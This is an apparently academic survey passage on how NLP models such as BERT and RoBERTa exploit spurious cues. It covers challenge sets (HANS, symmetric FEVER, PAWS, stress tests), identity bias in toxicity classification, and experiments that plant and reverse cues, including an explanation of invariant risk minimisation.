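Unfamiliar words, missing knowledge and complicated grammar can all lower a model's score on a difficult test, usually by making its answers erratic and pushing its accuracy towards chance. A model that picked one of the three MNLI labels at random would get 67% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right, because two of the labels count as correct. A score of 0% to 16% means that the model gives the same wrong answer almost every time, so something in the input must be causing that answer.

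We need the entailed pairs to interpret this result. On the subsequence pairs, BERT got 4% of the non-entailed pairs right and 99% of the entailed ones, which is what we would expect from a model that follows the heuristic. If it had got only 50% of the entailed pairs right, its errors would need a more complicated explanation. BERT's average over all six parts of HANS is about 55%, which looks like guessing but combines 97% on entailed pairs with 12% on non-entailed ones.

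An ordinary test would not reveal this. If BERT were equally accurate on the MNLI pairs with full lexical overlap, 89% of which are entailed, it would score about 88% on them, which is higher than its 84% on the full MNLI test.

HANS alone can't prove that overlap is the cause, because it has no pairs with less than full overlap for comparison. The models might predict entailment for any short, simple sentences about doctors and lawyers. Two other results make overlap the more likely explanation. BERT scored 84% on MNLI, which it could not have done by predicting entailment for everything. It also gave entailment a lower probability when *UNMASK* edited MNLI pairs to reduce their overlap.

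### Fact checking with every claim both true and false

FEVER is a fact-checking dataset in which a model reads a claim and evidence from Wikipedia and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is not enough to tell. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, fine-tuned BERT on the claims alone, and it still got 61.7% right, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Annotators had written false claims by altering true ones, often by negating them. In the training data, 83% of occurrences of "did not" are in refuted claims.

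A classifier could also use factual knowledge to recognise a false claim. To test this, Schuster and colleagues trained a simpler claim-only network twice, with different word vectors. It scored 57.3% with pretrained vectors, which carry some knowledge of the world, and 54.1% with random ones, so most of its success came from the wording of the claims.

They then built a test set in which a claim's wording does not predict its label. They took a FEVER pair, such as the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor" with evidence that he is English, and wrote a second pair whose claim and evidence both state a contrary fact, here that he is American. The evidence supports the claim in both pairs. Swapping the claims gives two more pairs, in which the evidence refutes the claim. Every claim and every piece of evidence appears once with each label, so any phrase goes with "supports" half the time, and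 a rule that uses only the claim scores exactly 50%.

The symmetric set has 956 such pairs, built from 239 originals. Two people who checked 285 of them agreed with the labels 94% of the time. BERT scored 86.2% on ordinary supported and refuted pairs and 58.3% on the symmetric set. NSMN, the leading FEVER system at the time, fell from 81.8% to 58.7%. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) later reported similar results for BERT, 85.6% and 55.1%.

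Cues in the claims probably explain much of this drop, but not necessarily all of it. Half of the pairs have invented evidence, including a passage in which Aristotle never visited Athens. BERT was pretrained on Wikipedia, so it may have relied on facts learned there instead of the evidence. It would still be failing at the task, but not because of a surface cue. The original pairs were also limited to ones that NSMN had labelled correctly, which may have favoured claims with strong cues.

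### Arguments in mirror image

Niven and Kao (2019) built a test set on a similar idea in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*. In the original task, a model gets a claim, a reason for it and two possible warrants, which are unstated assumptions that could link the reason to the claim. The model must pick the warrant that makes the argument work. For example, if the claim is "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google, the correct warrant is "Other search engines don't redirect to Google" and the incorrect one is "All other search engines redirect to Google".

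The larger version of BERT reached 77% in the best of 20 runs, only three points below the average for untrained people. This was surprising, since the task requires knowledge of topics such as search engines and monopolies and has only 1,210 training examples. Niven and Kao found that "not" was a useful cue. Across the dataset, it appears in exactly one of the two warrants in 64% of the examples, and that warrant is correct in 61% of those. The latter figure falls to 52% in the test portion, however, so BERT must also have used other cues.

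BERT scored up to 71% when it saw only the warrants. Adding the reason raised its best score by four points, and adding the claim raised it by two. Niven and Kao add these gains to the 71% and conclude that cues account for all of BERT's 77%. This sum is unconvincing because it combines the best runs of separate experiments. Adding either the reason or the claim lowered the median score.

Niven and Kao's challenge set is stronger evidence. The task is to choose which of two warrants connects a reason to a claim. For each example, they added a copy with the claim negated, so that the other warrant became correct. For instance, when the claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly, the correct warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google. Each warrant is now right once and wrong once, so its wording no longer predicts the label. BERT, trained on the original data, averaged 50%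 accuracy on this set and reached 53% in its best run.

BERT's score of 50% shows that it had learned almost nothing about how warrants relate to claims. It must therefore have reached 77% on the original test by using something that stopped helping once the claims were negated. The score does not show whether BERT was following a cue or guessing, since either would give 50% on a balanced set.

### Paraphrases with the words rearranged

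Quora Question Pairs contains 400,000 pairs of questions, labelled by whether the two mean the same thing. About 1,000 pairs consist of the same words in a different order, and 80% of these are paraphrases. Training on this data therefore does little to teach a model that "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" mean different things.

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) provides many more such pairs. A program labels the words of a sentence by type, such as adjective or place name, and then swaps words of the same type, turning "Can a bad person become good?" into "Can a good person become bad?". The program keeps the new sentence only if a language model scores it as about as natural as the original. Only about 3% of the sentences led to a usable pair. Annotators then corrected or rejected the new sentences, and five people judged whether each pair was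 a paraphrase. The final data includes only pairs on which at least four agreed.

Swapping words usually changes the meaning, so Zhang and colleagues also generated paraphrases by translating Wikipedia sentences into German and back, which often changes the word order but not the meaning. In total, they produced 108,463 pairs.

Six models trained on the ordinary Quora data scored between 83% and 91% on the ordinary test, but between 29% and 39% on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. BERT fell from 90.5% to 33.5%. Only 31.3% of these PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so a model would score about 31% by labelling every pair a paraphrase and about 69% by labelling none. BERT's score is close to the 31% we would expect if it relied entirely on shared words.

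BERT reached 85% after training that included 11,988 PAWS pairs, so it could learn the task. A model that ignores most of the word order gained only one point from the same training pairs, which suggests that the pairs test word order and cannot easily be solved with another cue.

The table compares BERT's scores on the four sets with those of a rule that follows only the targeted cue.

| Challenge set | BERT, ordinary test | BERT, challenge set | Cue-only rule, challenge set |
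|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 84% | 55% | 50% |
| Symmetric FEVER | 86.2% | 58.3% | 50% |
| Mirrored arguments (best run) | 77% | 53% | 50% |
| PAWS, Quora part | 90.5% | 33.5% | about 31% |

### Stress tests and what an added phrase does

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, examined a sample of a leading NLI model's errors on MNLI and attributed 29% to word overlap and 13% to negation words. They then wrote programs to generate many sentence pairs that test for these and other weaknesses.

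Three of the tests add a phrase that is always true, so the correct label doesn't change. The negation test adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, and the word overlap test adds "and true is true". The length test adds "and true is true" five times to the premise. On the negation test, the accuracy of four of the best models of the time fell from 70–74% to 40–52%.

He and colleagues later ran the tests on BERT and reported an F1 score for each label. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a label that are correct, and recall is the share of the pairs with that label that it finds. On the negation test, BERT's F1 was 81.1 for contradiction, 56.5 for neutral and only 2.4 for entailment, so it labelled hardly any of the entailed pairs correctly.

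The scores suggest that BERT did not take "not" as a sign of contradiction. If it had labeled most of the entailed pairs as contradictions, its predictions of contradiction would have been wrong far too often for an F1 of 81.1. It must have labeled most of them neutral. Naik and colleagues found that the older models also wrongly predicted neutral more often on this test, but not contradiction.

The phrase without a negation, "and true is true", lowered the accuracy of the four older models by 20 points on average, nearly as much as the 25 points for "and false is not true". BERT's F1 for entailment was also very low with the first phrase, at 19.2. Naik and colleagues suggest that the extra words matter mainly because they do not occur in the premise, which reduces the word overlap between the two sentences and stops the models from predicting entailment. If so, the models are still relying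 on a surface cue, but the cue is overlap rather than negation.

The correlation shift does not fully explain the drop in accuracy, because the phrases also make the sentences strange and the cue more common. About a fifth of the MNLI hypotheses in the *UNMASK* sample contain a negation word, compared with all hypotheses in the negation test.

A retraining experiment supports the idea that the strangeness matters. Naik and colleagues added the phrase "false is not true" to a copy of every training pair and retrained a simple network. Its accuracy on the negation test rose from 51% to 69%, close to its ordinary score. But accuracy fell to 49% when they replaced the phrase with "green is not red", because the network had learned to ignore one particular phrase rather than to handle irrelevant negation.

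Another of their tests uses a program to replace one word of a real MNLI sentence with its opposite, rather than adding a phrase. For example, "I love the Cinderella story" becomes "I hate the Cinderella story". The two sentences contradict each other but share almost all their words. Guessing would get 33% of these pairs right. Five of six models got between 6% and 15%, and the sixth got 36%. On average, 86% of the models' errors were predictions of entailment. The labels are noisier than those of HANS, since annotators confirmed a contradiction in only 86% of the pairs they checked, but the noise is much too small to explain such low scores.

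### Differences between training runs and between models

A single score on a challenge set can mislead because it may depend on chance in training. *UNMASK* trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI three times each, changing only the random seed, a number that sets random choices such as the order of the training examples. The table gives mean accuracy on HANS in percent, with the standard deviation across the three runs.

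| Part of HANS | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Not entailed, lexical overlap | 9.5 ± 9.8 | 80.5 ± 5.5 |
| Not entailed, subsequence | 1.4 ± 1.2 | 30.2 ± 6.7 |
| Not entailed, constituent | 5.3 ± 0.9 | 40.7 ± 4.4 |
| All pairs | 52.4 ± 1.7 | 74.5 ± 1.4 |

These 2026 figures are a useful baseline for training without debiasing. BERT's scores on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs had a standard deviation larger than their mean. With three runs, this requires at least one score below 4% and another above 19%. On MNLI itself, the mean was 84.6% and the standard deviation was only 0.2 points.

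The small number of conflicting pairs in MNLI could explain the difference. Two versions of BERT that treat those pairs differently will have almost the same training loss, so training does little to favour one over the other. A gain of a few points on HANS therefore means little if it comes from a single run, and a stable score on the ordinary test does not guarantee stable behaviour elsewhere.

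RoBERTa scored 74.5% overall, with about 98% on entailed pairs and about 50% on non-entailed ones. Its improvement over BERT was also uneven. It got most of the lexical overlap pairs right but was still wrong on about 70% of the subsequence pairs, so a model can largely overcome one form of a heuristic and still follow a narrower form.

Both models trained on the same MNLI pairs, including the same 261 that conflict with lexical overlap, so RoBERTa's larger number of correct answers can't come from seeing more counterexamples in MNLI. Plausibly, its more thorough pretraining helped it generalise better from the few it saw. It may also have started with a more accurate representation of who does what to whom. The HANS scores alone do not distinguish between these possibilities.

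### Objections to challenge sets

Critics can object that models fail on template sentences because the sentences are unnatural. Some HANS sentences are odd, and people find them difficult. McCoy and colleagues excluded 105 crowd workers who got simple control questions wrong, and the remaining 95 averaged 76% on HANS. Crowd workers in an earlier study had averaged 92% on MNLI. Three linguists who did not know the dataset got 97% on HANS, so the labels are sound, but people have to read carefully to answer correctly.

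The subsequence part is especially hard because it includes sentences that mislead human readers too, such as "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived". In an earlier psychology experiment, people read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", and some then said that Jerry had played the violin.

But difficulty alone does not explain the pattern of the models' errors. The crowd workers were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), while the models labeled nearly every pair as entailed. BERT also scored 0% on subject-object swaps, which are ordinary short sentences. Models made similar errors on PAWS and on the test with opposites, both of which start from real text. The objection is stronger against the stress tests with added phrases, even though annotators agreed with 91% of the labels on the word overlap test.

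A low score may reflect a lack of ability rather than reliance on a cue. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of methods for finding weaknesses in NLI models, describes a way to separate the two. Researchers train the finished model on a small part of the challenge set and test it on the rest. If it does well, the original training data probably lacked the right examples. He and colleagues cite a study that used this method and traced the failures on the negation and word overlap stress tests to the data. The experiment with "green is not red" shows why an improved score needs a further check, since the model may only have learned the peculiarities of the new examples.

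The most serious limitation of these sets is that each tests for a cue somebody already knew about, so a low score is much stronger evidence that a model relies on cues than a high score is that it understands the text. A model that does well on HANS may still rely on hypothesis length or negation, and one that does well on symmetric FEVER may rely on cues that involve both the claim and the evidence. When McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT's score on HANS rose to nearly 100%, but they could learn little from that score about whether BERT relied on other cues.

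Challenge-set scores also don't measure how often a model would fail in use. Half of the HANS pairs conflict with the heuristic. Only 0.6% of the MNLI training pairs have full lexical overlap, and 11% of those conflict with it. Overall accuracy depends on how common conflicting pairs are, and whoever builds a challenge set chooses that proportion.

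## Shifts found in real text collections

Text that people wrote for their own purposes gives a better idea than a challenge set of how much correlation shift matters in practice, because nobody chooses how often a cue misleads in it. Researchers either look for parts of one collection where a model does badly or train a model on one collection and test it on others.

### Toxic comments and mentions of identity

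*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets with shifts that arise in real applications. One of them, CivilComments-WILDS, has about 450,000 comments that readers posted under online articles. At least ten crowd workers reviewed each comment, and a majority vote decided whether it was labeled toxic. Crowd workers also marked which of eight identities each comment mentions, regardless of the writer's own identity: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White.

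Here the cue is the mention of an identity. If comments that mention Black people are toxic more often than other comments, a classifier can lower its training loss by treating the mention as a sign of toxicity, and it will then flag harmless comments. To detect this, Koh and colleagues divide the comments that mention each of eight identities into toxic and non-toxic ones, which gives 16 groups. A model's worst-group accuracy is its lowest accuracy on any of these groups. The groups overlap because a comment can mention several identities, and many comments belong to none of them.

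The training and test comments come from different articles but the same platform, so average accuracy on the test set is an in-distribution score. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy the model would get if the test set contained only the group it does worst on. Such a test set would be an extreme correlation shift, since all comments in a group have the same label.

DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, had an accuracy of 92.2% on average and 56.0% on its worst group after ordinary training. *UNMASK* found nearly the same gap for BERT in 2026, with 92.6% on average and 59.0% on the worst group. RoBERTa does much better than BERT on HANS, but its worst-group accuracy here was lower, at 55.7%. *UNMASK* concludes that stronger pretraining helps models avoid relying on word overlap but does not help them separate identity from toxicity.

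Identity does not explain the whole gap, however. DistilBERT got only 57.4% of the toxic comments about other religions right, and it did worse on toxic comments in general, which are a minority of the data, than on non-toxic ones. When Koh and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, ignoring identity, its worst-group accuracy rose to 69.2% and its average accuracy fell to 89.8%, which narrowed the gap from 36 points to 21. RoBERTa's low score could also mean that it labels fewer comments toxic than BERT does.

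The effect of identity is easier to see in a model trained to do about equally well on both labels. The table shows this model's accuracy for each group. It also shows what share of the test comments mentioning each identity are toxic, calculated from the group sizes.

| Identity mentioned | Share toxic | Accuracy on non-toxic comments | Accuracy on toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 9% | 92.6% | 69.2% |
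| Female | 14% | 90.0% | 73.7% |
| Other religions | 15% | 87.4% | 72.0% |
| Male | 15% | 88.4% | 75.1% |
| Muslim | 23% | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| LGBTQ | 27% | 76.0% | 73.7% |
| White | 28% | 73.4% | 78.8% |
| Black | 32% | 72.2% | 79.6% |

The model wrongly flagged 28% of the harmless comments that mention Black people, compared with 7% of those that mention Christians. It also missed a larger share of the toxic comments about Christians than of those about Black people. We would expect this pattern from a model that treats the mention of an identity as evidence of whether a comment is toxic.

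But harmless comments about race may also be harder to judge, for example because they discuss racism using words found in insults. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that some groups may be intrinsically harder to judge or have noisier labels. They could not check this by training a model on one group alone, because fewer than 4% of the training comments mention Black people.

*UNMASK* gives more direct evidence. Its edits showed that both BERT and RoBERTa use its ten cues for toxicity. Six of these cues contain identity words, and together those six cover every identity except male and female. When the edit removed one cue and kept the others, nine of the ten cues still had an effect on BERT, so BERT must use at least five of the six identity cues.

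### Examples from unseen annotators

The habits of individual annotators can also link wording to labels. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied this with BERT on MNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. A few people wrote most of the questions in both sets, and one person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA. BERT could often recognise the most productive CommonsenseQA writers from their questions, with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91. For MNLI the scores were below 0.5.

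Geva and colleagues put all the examples written by certain annotators in the test set and trained on the rest. When they held out five less productive annotators at a time, accuracy on OpenBookQA was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size, in all five trials. Results on the other two datasets were mixed. On MNLI, the change in accuracy ranged from a drop of 4.6 points to a gain of 2.5.

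A drop could mean that the held-out annotators wrote harder examples. To test this, the researchers held out one productive annotator at a time and moved 10% to 30% of that person's examples into the training data, removing other examples to keep its size constant. This should help a lot if the model only lacks experience with the annotator's habits, but little if the examples are hard in themselves. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on both question datasets and hardly changed on MNLI. The researchers concluded that differences between MNLI annotators mostly reflect how difficult their examples are.

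MNLI may still contain annotation artifacts, because holding out annotators can only reveal habits that differ between them. Its 380 annotators worked from similar instructions, and a widely shared habit, such as negating the premise to write a contradiction, appears in both training and test data no matter whom the researchers hold out.

### From MultiNLI to SNLI and Adversarial NLI

Testing a model on a second dataset also does little to expose its reliance on surface cues when the annotators of both datasets followed similar procedures. In *UNMASK*, BERT trained on MNLI scored 80.1% on SNLI, only a few points less than on MNLI, and RoBERTa scored 84.3% on SNLI. Negation, for example, is associated with contradiction in both datasets, so a model that relies on it loses little accuracy when trained on one and tested on the other.

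Scores on Adversarial NLI (ANLI) are far lower. Its annotators wrote hypotheses to fool a model, mostly for premises from Wikipedia. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned T5, a text-generating model, on MNLI. It scored 89.4% on MNLI and 36.2% on ANLI, where guessing would get 33%. Even a version of BERT that *UNMASK* had trained to rely less on negation scored only 23%, 28% and 30% on ANLI's three parts.

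A low score on ANLI is weaker evidence that a model relies on a particular heuristic than a low score on HANS is. ANLI's annotators looked for examples that a model got wrong for any reason, so another model with similar weaknesses will also do badly on them. These weaknesses may include reliance on surface cues and gaps in knowledge or reasoning.

### How broad benchmarks choose their test sets

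*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) keeps the training data for eight tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language understanding tests, and adds 15 OOD datasets. Most are popular public datasets that have the same labels but come from other domains. For example, a model trained on film reviews also has to classify Amazon product reviews. Averaged over the models tested, scores fell by 20% of their in-distribution value. The best model, ELECTRA-large, fell from 89.2 to 74.6.

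The researchers also gave people a few examples from the original datasets and asked them to label the new ones. Human scores fell from 87.1 on the original datasets to 80.1 on the new ones. People are unlikely to learn a training set's subtle cues from a few examples, so some of the models' drop probably comes from harder texts or different labelling conventions. Still, the models' scores fell by 20% on average, compared with 8% for people.

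Yuan and colleagues argued that earlier benchmarks were too easy because their OOD datasets were often similar to the training data. Their benchmark, BOSS, covers five tasks, each with one training dataset and three OOD datasets. They required the training dataset to be large and varied. To compare datasets, they converted each text to a vector with a language model, averaged the vectors for each dataset, and measured how similar the averages were. They looked for OOD datasets that differed from the training data and from each other, and preferred those on which a trained model lost the most accuracy.

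For sentiment, they trained T5 on Amazon reviews and tested it on several candidates:

| Test data | Accuracy | In BOSS |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon product reviews (training source) | 90.9% | Yes, as training data |
| IMDb film reviews | 92.7% | No |
| Yelp reviews | 89.3% | No |
| SST film reviews | 75.2% | Yes |
| SemEval tweets | 49.9% | Yes |
| DynaSent adversarial sentences | 47.4% | Yes |

The model did as well on IMDb as on its training source, perhaps partly because IMDb has no neutral reviews. BOSS excludes such easy cases by design. Its results show how badly a model can fail on existing data, but the average drop on BOSS is a poor guide to the drop to expect on a new collection.

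### Does OOD accuracy follow in-distribution accuracy?

Yang and colleagues found a roughly linear, positive relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores on most tasks. The exception was MRPC, a small paraphrase dataset, where models with higher in-distribution scores tended to have lower out-of-distribution scores. Such a pattern should sometimes appear if models often gain in-distribution accuracy by relying on cues, but Yang and colleagues suggest that limited test data may explain it.

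Yuan and colleagues varied model size, the amount of training data, the number of training steps and the number of trainable parameters. For sentiment and most toxicity tests, out-of-distribution accuracy rose linearly with in-distribution accuracy, but more slowly. For question answering, it rose slowly at first and then faster.

In natural language inference, out-of-distribution accuracy mostly followed a V shape. As accuracy on MNLI improved, accuracy on ANLI first fell and then rose. Yuan and colleagues suggest that weaker models first learn an easier "distractor task", such as detecting word overlap, and that stronger models learn to ignore it. This is plausible, but ANLI accuracy only varied between about 28% and 38%, which is close to chance. The way ANLI was built could also produce a V. Annotators wrote its examples to fool particular models, so another model would do worse as it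 became more like those models and better once it surpassed them.

Models that did better on the toxicity dataset Civil Comments consistently did worse on AdvCivil, which Yuan and colleagues made by altering Civil Comments texts with automated attacks on a model. They think the attacks may remove cues that better models rely on more. Because the data comes from a search for errors, we can't use it to estimate how often better performance on one dataset goes with worse performance on another when texts aren't selected this way.

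A positive relation does not show that models ignore cues. Suppose a cue points to the right label in 90% of training examples. Hypothetical model A scores 90% on examples where the cue matches the label and 80% on examples where it conflicts with the label. Model B relies more on the cue and scores 98% and 60%, respectively.

| Aligned share of test examples | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (as in training) | 89% | 94.2% |
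| 80% | 88% | 90.4% |
| 50% | 85% | 79% |

Model B scores higher as long as more than 71% of the test examples are aligned. If the cue is only slightly weaker in a new collection, the two models will rank in the same order as on the in-distribution test, even though B is 20 points worse on conflicting examples.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the test sets in many popular benchmarks do not change the cues in a way that harms the model. They say this explains why higher in-distribution accuracy usually goes with higher out-of-distribution accuracy on these benchmarks, and why ordinary training often gives the best out-of-distribution results.

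Pooling can also hide a harmful change within a test set. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed a method that searches OOD data for subsets where the positive relation breaks down, and found them in widely used benchmarks. A search through enough examples could find some by chance, but the examples in these subsets also resemble each other in meaning, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

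Different out-of-distribution datasets can also favour different models. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) trained language models from two families on 32 SNLI examples and tested them on seven other datasets, where chance is 50%. OPT-13B was best on MNLI (71.9%) and HANS (57.1%), while OLMo2-32B was best on ANLI (52.9%) and PAWS (57.0%). Most scores were close to chance, so these differences are only suggestive, but they are a reason not to judge robustness from one dataset.

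More training data from one source does not always help. *Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (2025) used 19 datasets related to NLI to test models that explain their answers. Models fine-tuned on a few examples did surprisingly well compared with models fine-tuned on a full dataset. They may have learned fewer of the dataset's cues, but the study did not test why some datasets suited some models better than others, and lists topic, text structure and labelling schemes as factors to investigate.

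### Separating cues from other changes

When a model trained on film reviews is tested on tweets, a drop in accuracy could come from new topics, sentence lengths, vocabulary or annotation rules, as well as from surface cues that no longer predict the label.

Researchers can check whether a model scores lower on new data because that data is harder. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* does this with two measures, the source drop and the target drop. Suppose a model scores 90% on its own domain and 75% on a new one, while the same kind of model trained on the new domain scores 78% there. The source drop is 90 − 75 = 15 points, and the target drop is 78 − 75 = 3 points. The other 12 points of the source drop reflect the difficulty of the new domain. Across more than 14,000 shifts, the study found that a harder domain often explained a large source drop.

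Koh and colleagues recommend comparing models on the same test data where possible. The target drop does this by measuring how far a model trained elsewhere scores below one trained on the new domain when both are tested on that domain. But it does not isolate the effect of surface cues. The model trained on the new domain can learn the cues there, which raises its score and makes the drop larger. Unfamiliar words and topics also add to the drop by lowering the other model's score.

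Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, ask more specifically whether a cue is what makes a group hard. They train the same model twice, once normally and once with more weight on examples from small groups, so that relying on the cue pays less. They then compare the probabilities that the two models give to the correct labels in the worst group:

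K = log [P(correct labels | reweighted model) / P(correct labels | ordinary model)]

If K is well above zero, discouraging use of the cue makes the group easier. As a check, Bell and colleagues artificially strengthened the cue in two image datasets, and K rose as expected.

With BERT, K was 1.00 for CivilComments and −0.15 for MultiNLI, where the usual cue is negation. Ordinary BERT did much better on some MultiNLI groups than on others, but reweighting did not help with the worst one. The edits in *UNMASK* show that negation does influence BERT, so probably either the worst group is also hard for other reasons or reweighting failed to remove the influence. The high K for CivilComments is also ambiguous, because giving small groups more weight also gives toxic comments more weight, and balancing the labels alone improves worst-group accuracy.

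Changing individual examples gives more control than comparing collections. *MERGE* (2025) replaces single expressions in NLI pairs without changing the correct label, and finds that both fine-tuned models and large language models generalise poorly to the new versions. Genre and annotation rules stay the same, so they cannot explain the errors. But the replacements do not target a known cue, so the errors may also come from sensitivity to particular words.

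Contrast sets use small edits that change the correct label. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) found that these sets still exposed major weaknesses in models, even though some popular OOD datasets were no longer informative for those models.

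## Experiments that plant a cue and then reverse it

Accuracy on a new text collection can fall for several reasons at once. To isolate the effect of a correlation shift, experimenters can plant a cue in an ordinary dataset. They insert a word or select examples so that the cue agrees with the label at a chosen rate in the training data. They then change that rate in the test data. The task, class frequencies and source of the texts stay the same, so a fall in accuracy should come from the changed link between cue and label.

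### A label word in front of the hypothesis

To test a debiasing method on SNLI, He and colleagues used this design with a label name as the cue. They added the name to the start of each hypothesis, as in "contradiction and [original hypothesis]". In the training set, the name was the correct label with a probability they called the cheating rate, and a random label otherwise. In the test set it was always random, so the cue became uninformative rather than reversed.

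A mild bias had little effect on the accuracy of three networks, including BERT, that were trained in the ordinary way. Their accuracy fell clearly once the cheating rate passed 0.6, and at 0.9 it was about 20 points lower than without the cue. BERT did slightly better than the two older networks.

A random label is correct a third of the time, so at a cheating rate of 0.9 the word is wrong in 6.7% of the training pairs. That is more than 36,000 of SNLI's 549,367 training pairs, whereas only 261 MNLI pairs conflict with lexical overlap. The networks relied on the word despite the tens of thousands of counterexamples in SNLI.

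At a cheating rate of 1, all the networks guessed at random on the test set. At this rate, a network can label every training pair correctly either by working out how the sentences are related or by repeating the label at the front, so the training loss doesn't favor the first, intended approach. Giving less weight to pairs that the cue predicts correctly doesn't help, because there are no other pairs. A method needs information from outside the training data to recover, such as new pairs with the wrong label at the front or the knowledge that this label is irrelevant.

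### Full reversal on SNLI

Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, planted a similar cue and then reversed it. They put one of three artificial tokens in front of each SNLI hypothesis. The token matched the label in 70% of examples in one half of the training data and 90% in the other. BERT scored 93.5% on test data where the token matched 80% of the time, 85.2% where it matched a third of the time, and 79.2% where it never matched. A version trained without the tokens scored 89% to 90% on all three test sets.

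These figures imply that BERT got about 97% of the aligned pairs and 79% of the conflicting pairs right. It clearly used the token, but a rule based only on the token would have scored 0% after the reversal. Dranker and colleagues point out that BERT can predict about 90% of SNLI labels from the sentences themselves, while the token was right only 80% of the time. Training therefore put little pressure on BERT to depend heavily on the token.

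### Three ways a cue can arise

A cue can correlate with a label because the label causes the cue, because something else influences both, or because of how the examples were selected. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues tested all three cases in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026). They used 100,000 Amazon book reviews labelled helpful or unhelpful, 127,600 AG News articles on four topics, and 87,533 IMDB film plots labelled thriller or romance. They divided the training data into two parts, called environments, in which the cue correlates with the label to different degrees.

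One experiment made the cue an effect of the label by inserting a word that depended on the label, such as "sun" or "moon", before every "the", "of" and similar word. The inserted word matched the label in 70% of examples in one training environment and 90% in the other, but never in the test set.

To give the label and the inserted word a common cause, the researchers assigned each training example a hidden class, which was the true class in half of the examples and a random one in the rest. Where the hidden class differed from the true class, it often replaced the label. The inserted word matched the hidden class in all but 1% of examples in one environment and all but 10% in the other. At test, the word never matched the hidden class, and the researchers scored predictions against the true labels.

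The selection experiments created cues by choosing examples, without inserting anything into the text. In the training data, 70% or 90% of examples fitted a pattern, and in the test data every example broke it. In the Amazon training data, helpful reviews usually had high star ratings and unhelpful ones low ratings. In the IMDB data, romances usually had long descriptions and thrillers short ones. In the AG News data, each topic usually had articles of a certain length.

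In every case, DistilBERT converted the text into a vector of 768 numbers, and training adjusted only a linear layer on top. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the reversal, for ordinary training (ERM) and for invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method that uses the two environments.

| Origin of the cue | Dataset | ERM before | ERM after | IRM before | IRM after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
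| Label | Amazon | 81.4 | 11.7 | 75.8 | 67.2 |
| Label | AG News | 81.0 | 41.7 | 76.9 | 79.8 |
| Label | IMDB | 81.2 | 14.7 | 79.0 | 72.8 |
| Common cause | Amazon | 86.9 | 50.1 | 83.3 | 63.8 |
| Common cause | AG News | 86.2 | 24.4 | 74.5 | 69.9 |
| Common cause | IMDB | 74.0 | 62.2 | 71.8 | 69.1 |
| Selection | Amazon | 84.3 | 54.4 | 78.8 | 72.1 |
| Selection | AG News | 92.6 | 75.6 | 88.1 | 83.6 |
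| Selection | IMDB | 79.4 | 20.9 | 71.6 | 70.1 |

Random guessing would score 25% on AG News and 50% on the other two datasets. ERM lost between 12 and 70 points, and in three of the nine cases it scored far below chance.

No origin was consistently the worst. The common-cause cue did more damage than the others on AG News and less on IMDB, probably because its strength relative to the content varied. With the probabilities the researchers chose, the inserted word matched about 90% of the training labels on Amazon, while the true class matched 80%. On IMDB, the hidden class replaced fewer labels, so the word matched about 83% and the true class matched 87.5%. ERM lost 37 points on Amazon and 12 on IMDB.

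The selection results are harder to interpret, because the test set contains different kinds of text as well as a reversed cue. Long thrillers may be harder to recognise than short ones for reasons other than the reversed cue. But this can't explain most of the fall on IMDB, since IRM scored 70% on the same test.

### How invariant risk minimisation works

ERM pools the environments, whereas IRM keeps them apart and looks for a model that suits each of them. The practical version minimises

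Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (dRₑ(wΦ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

Here Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, and Φ is the model's output scores. The number w multiplies those scores and is fixed at 1. It is included only so that the loss can be differentiated with respect to it. The derivative shows whether the loss in that environment would fall if the model were more or less confident. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty.

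A cue with two values might predict the label correctly 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. If a rule follows this cue, ERM would give the cue's label a probability of 80%, or a score of ln 4 ≈ 1.39. This is too confident for the first environment, where the derivative is 1.39 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 0.139, and not confident enough for the second, where it is −0.139. The two derivatives cancel in the pooled loss, but the penalty squares them before adding them, which gives 0.038. With λ = 100, this adds 3.8 to a total loss of 1.0.

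A rule based on content that is right 80% of the time in both environments has the same total loss of 1.0, so the two rules tie under ERM. But the content rule's derivatives are zero, so it has no penalty and scores better under IRM.

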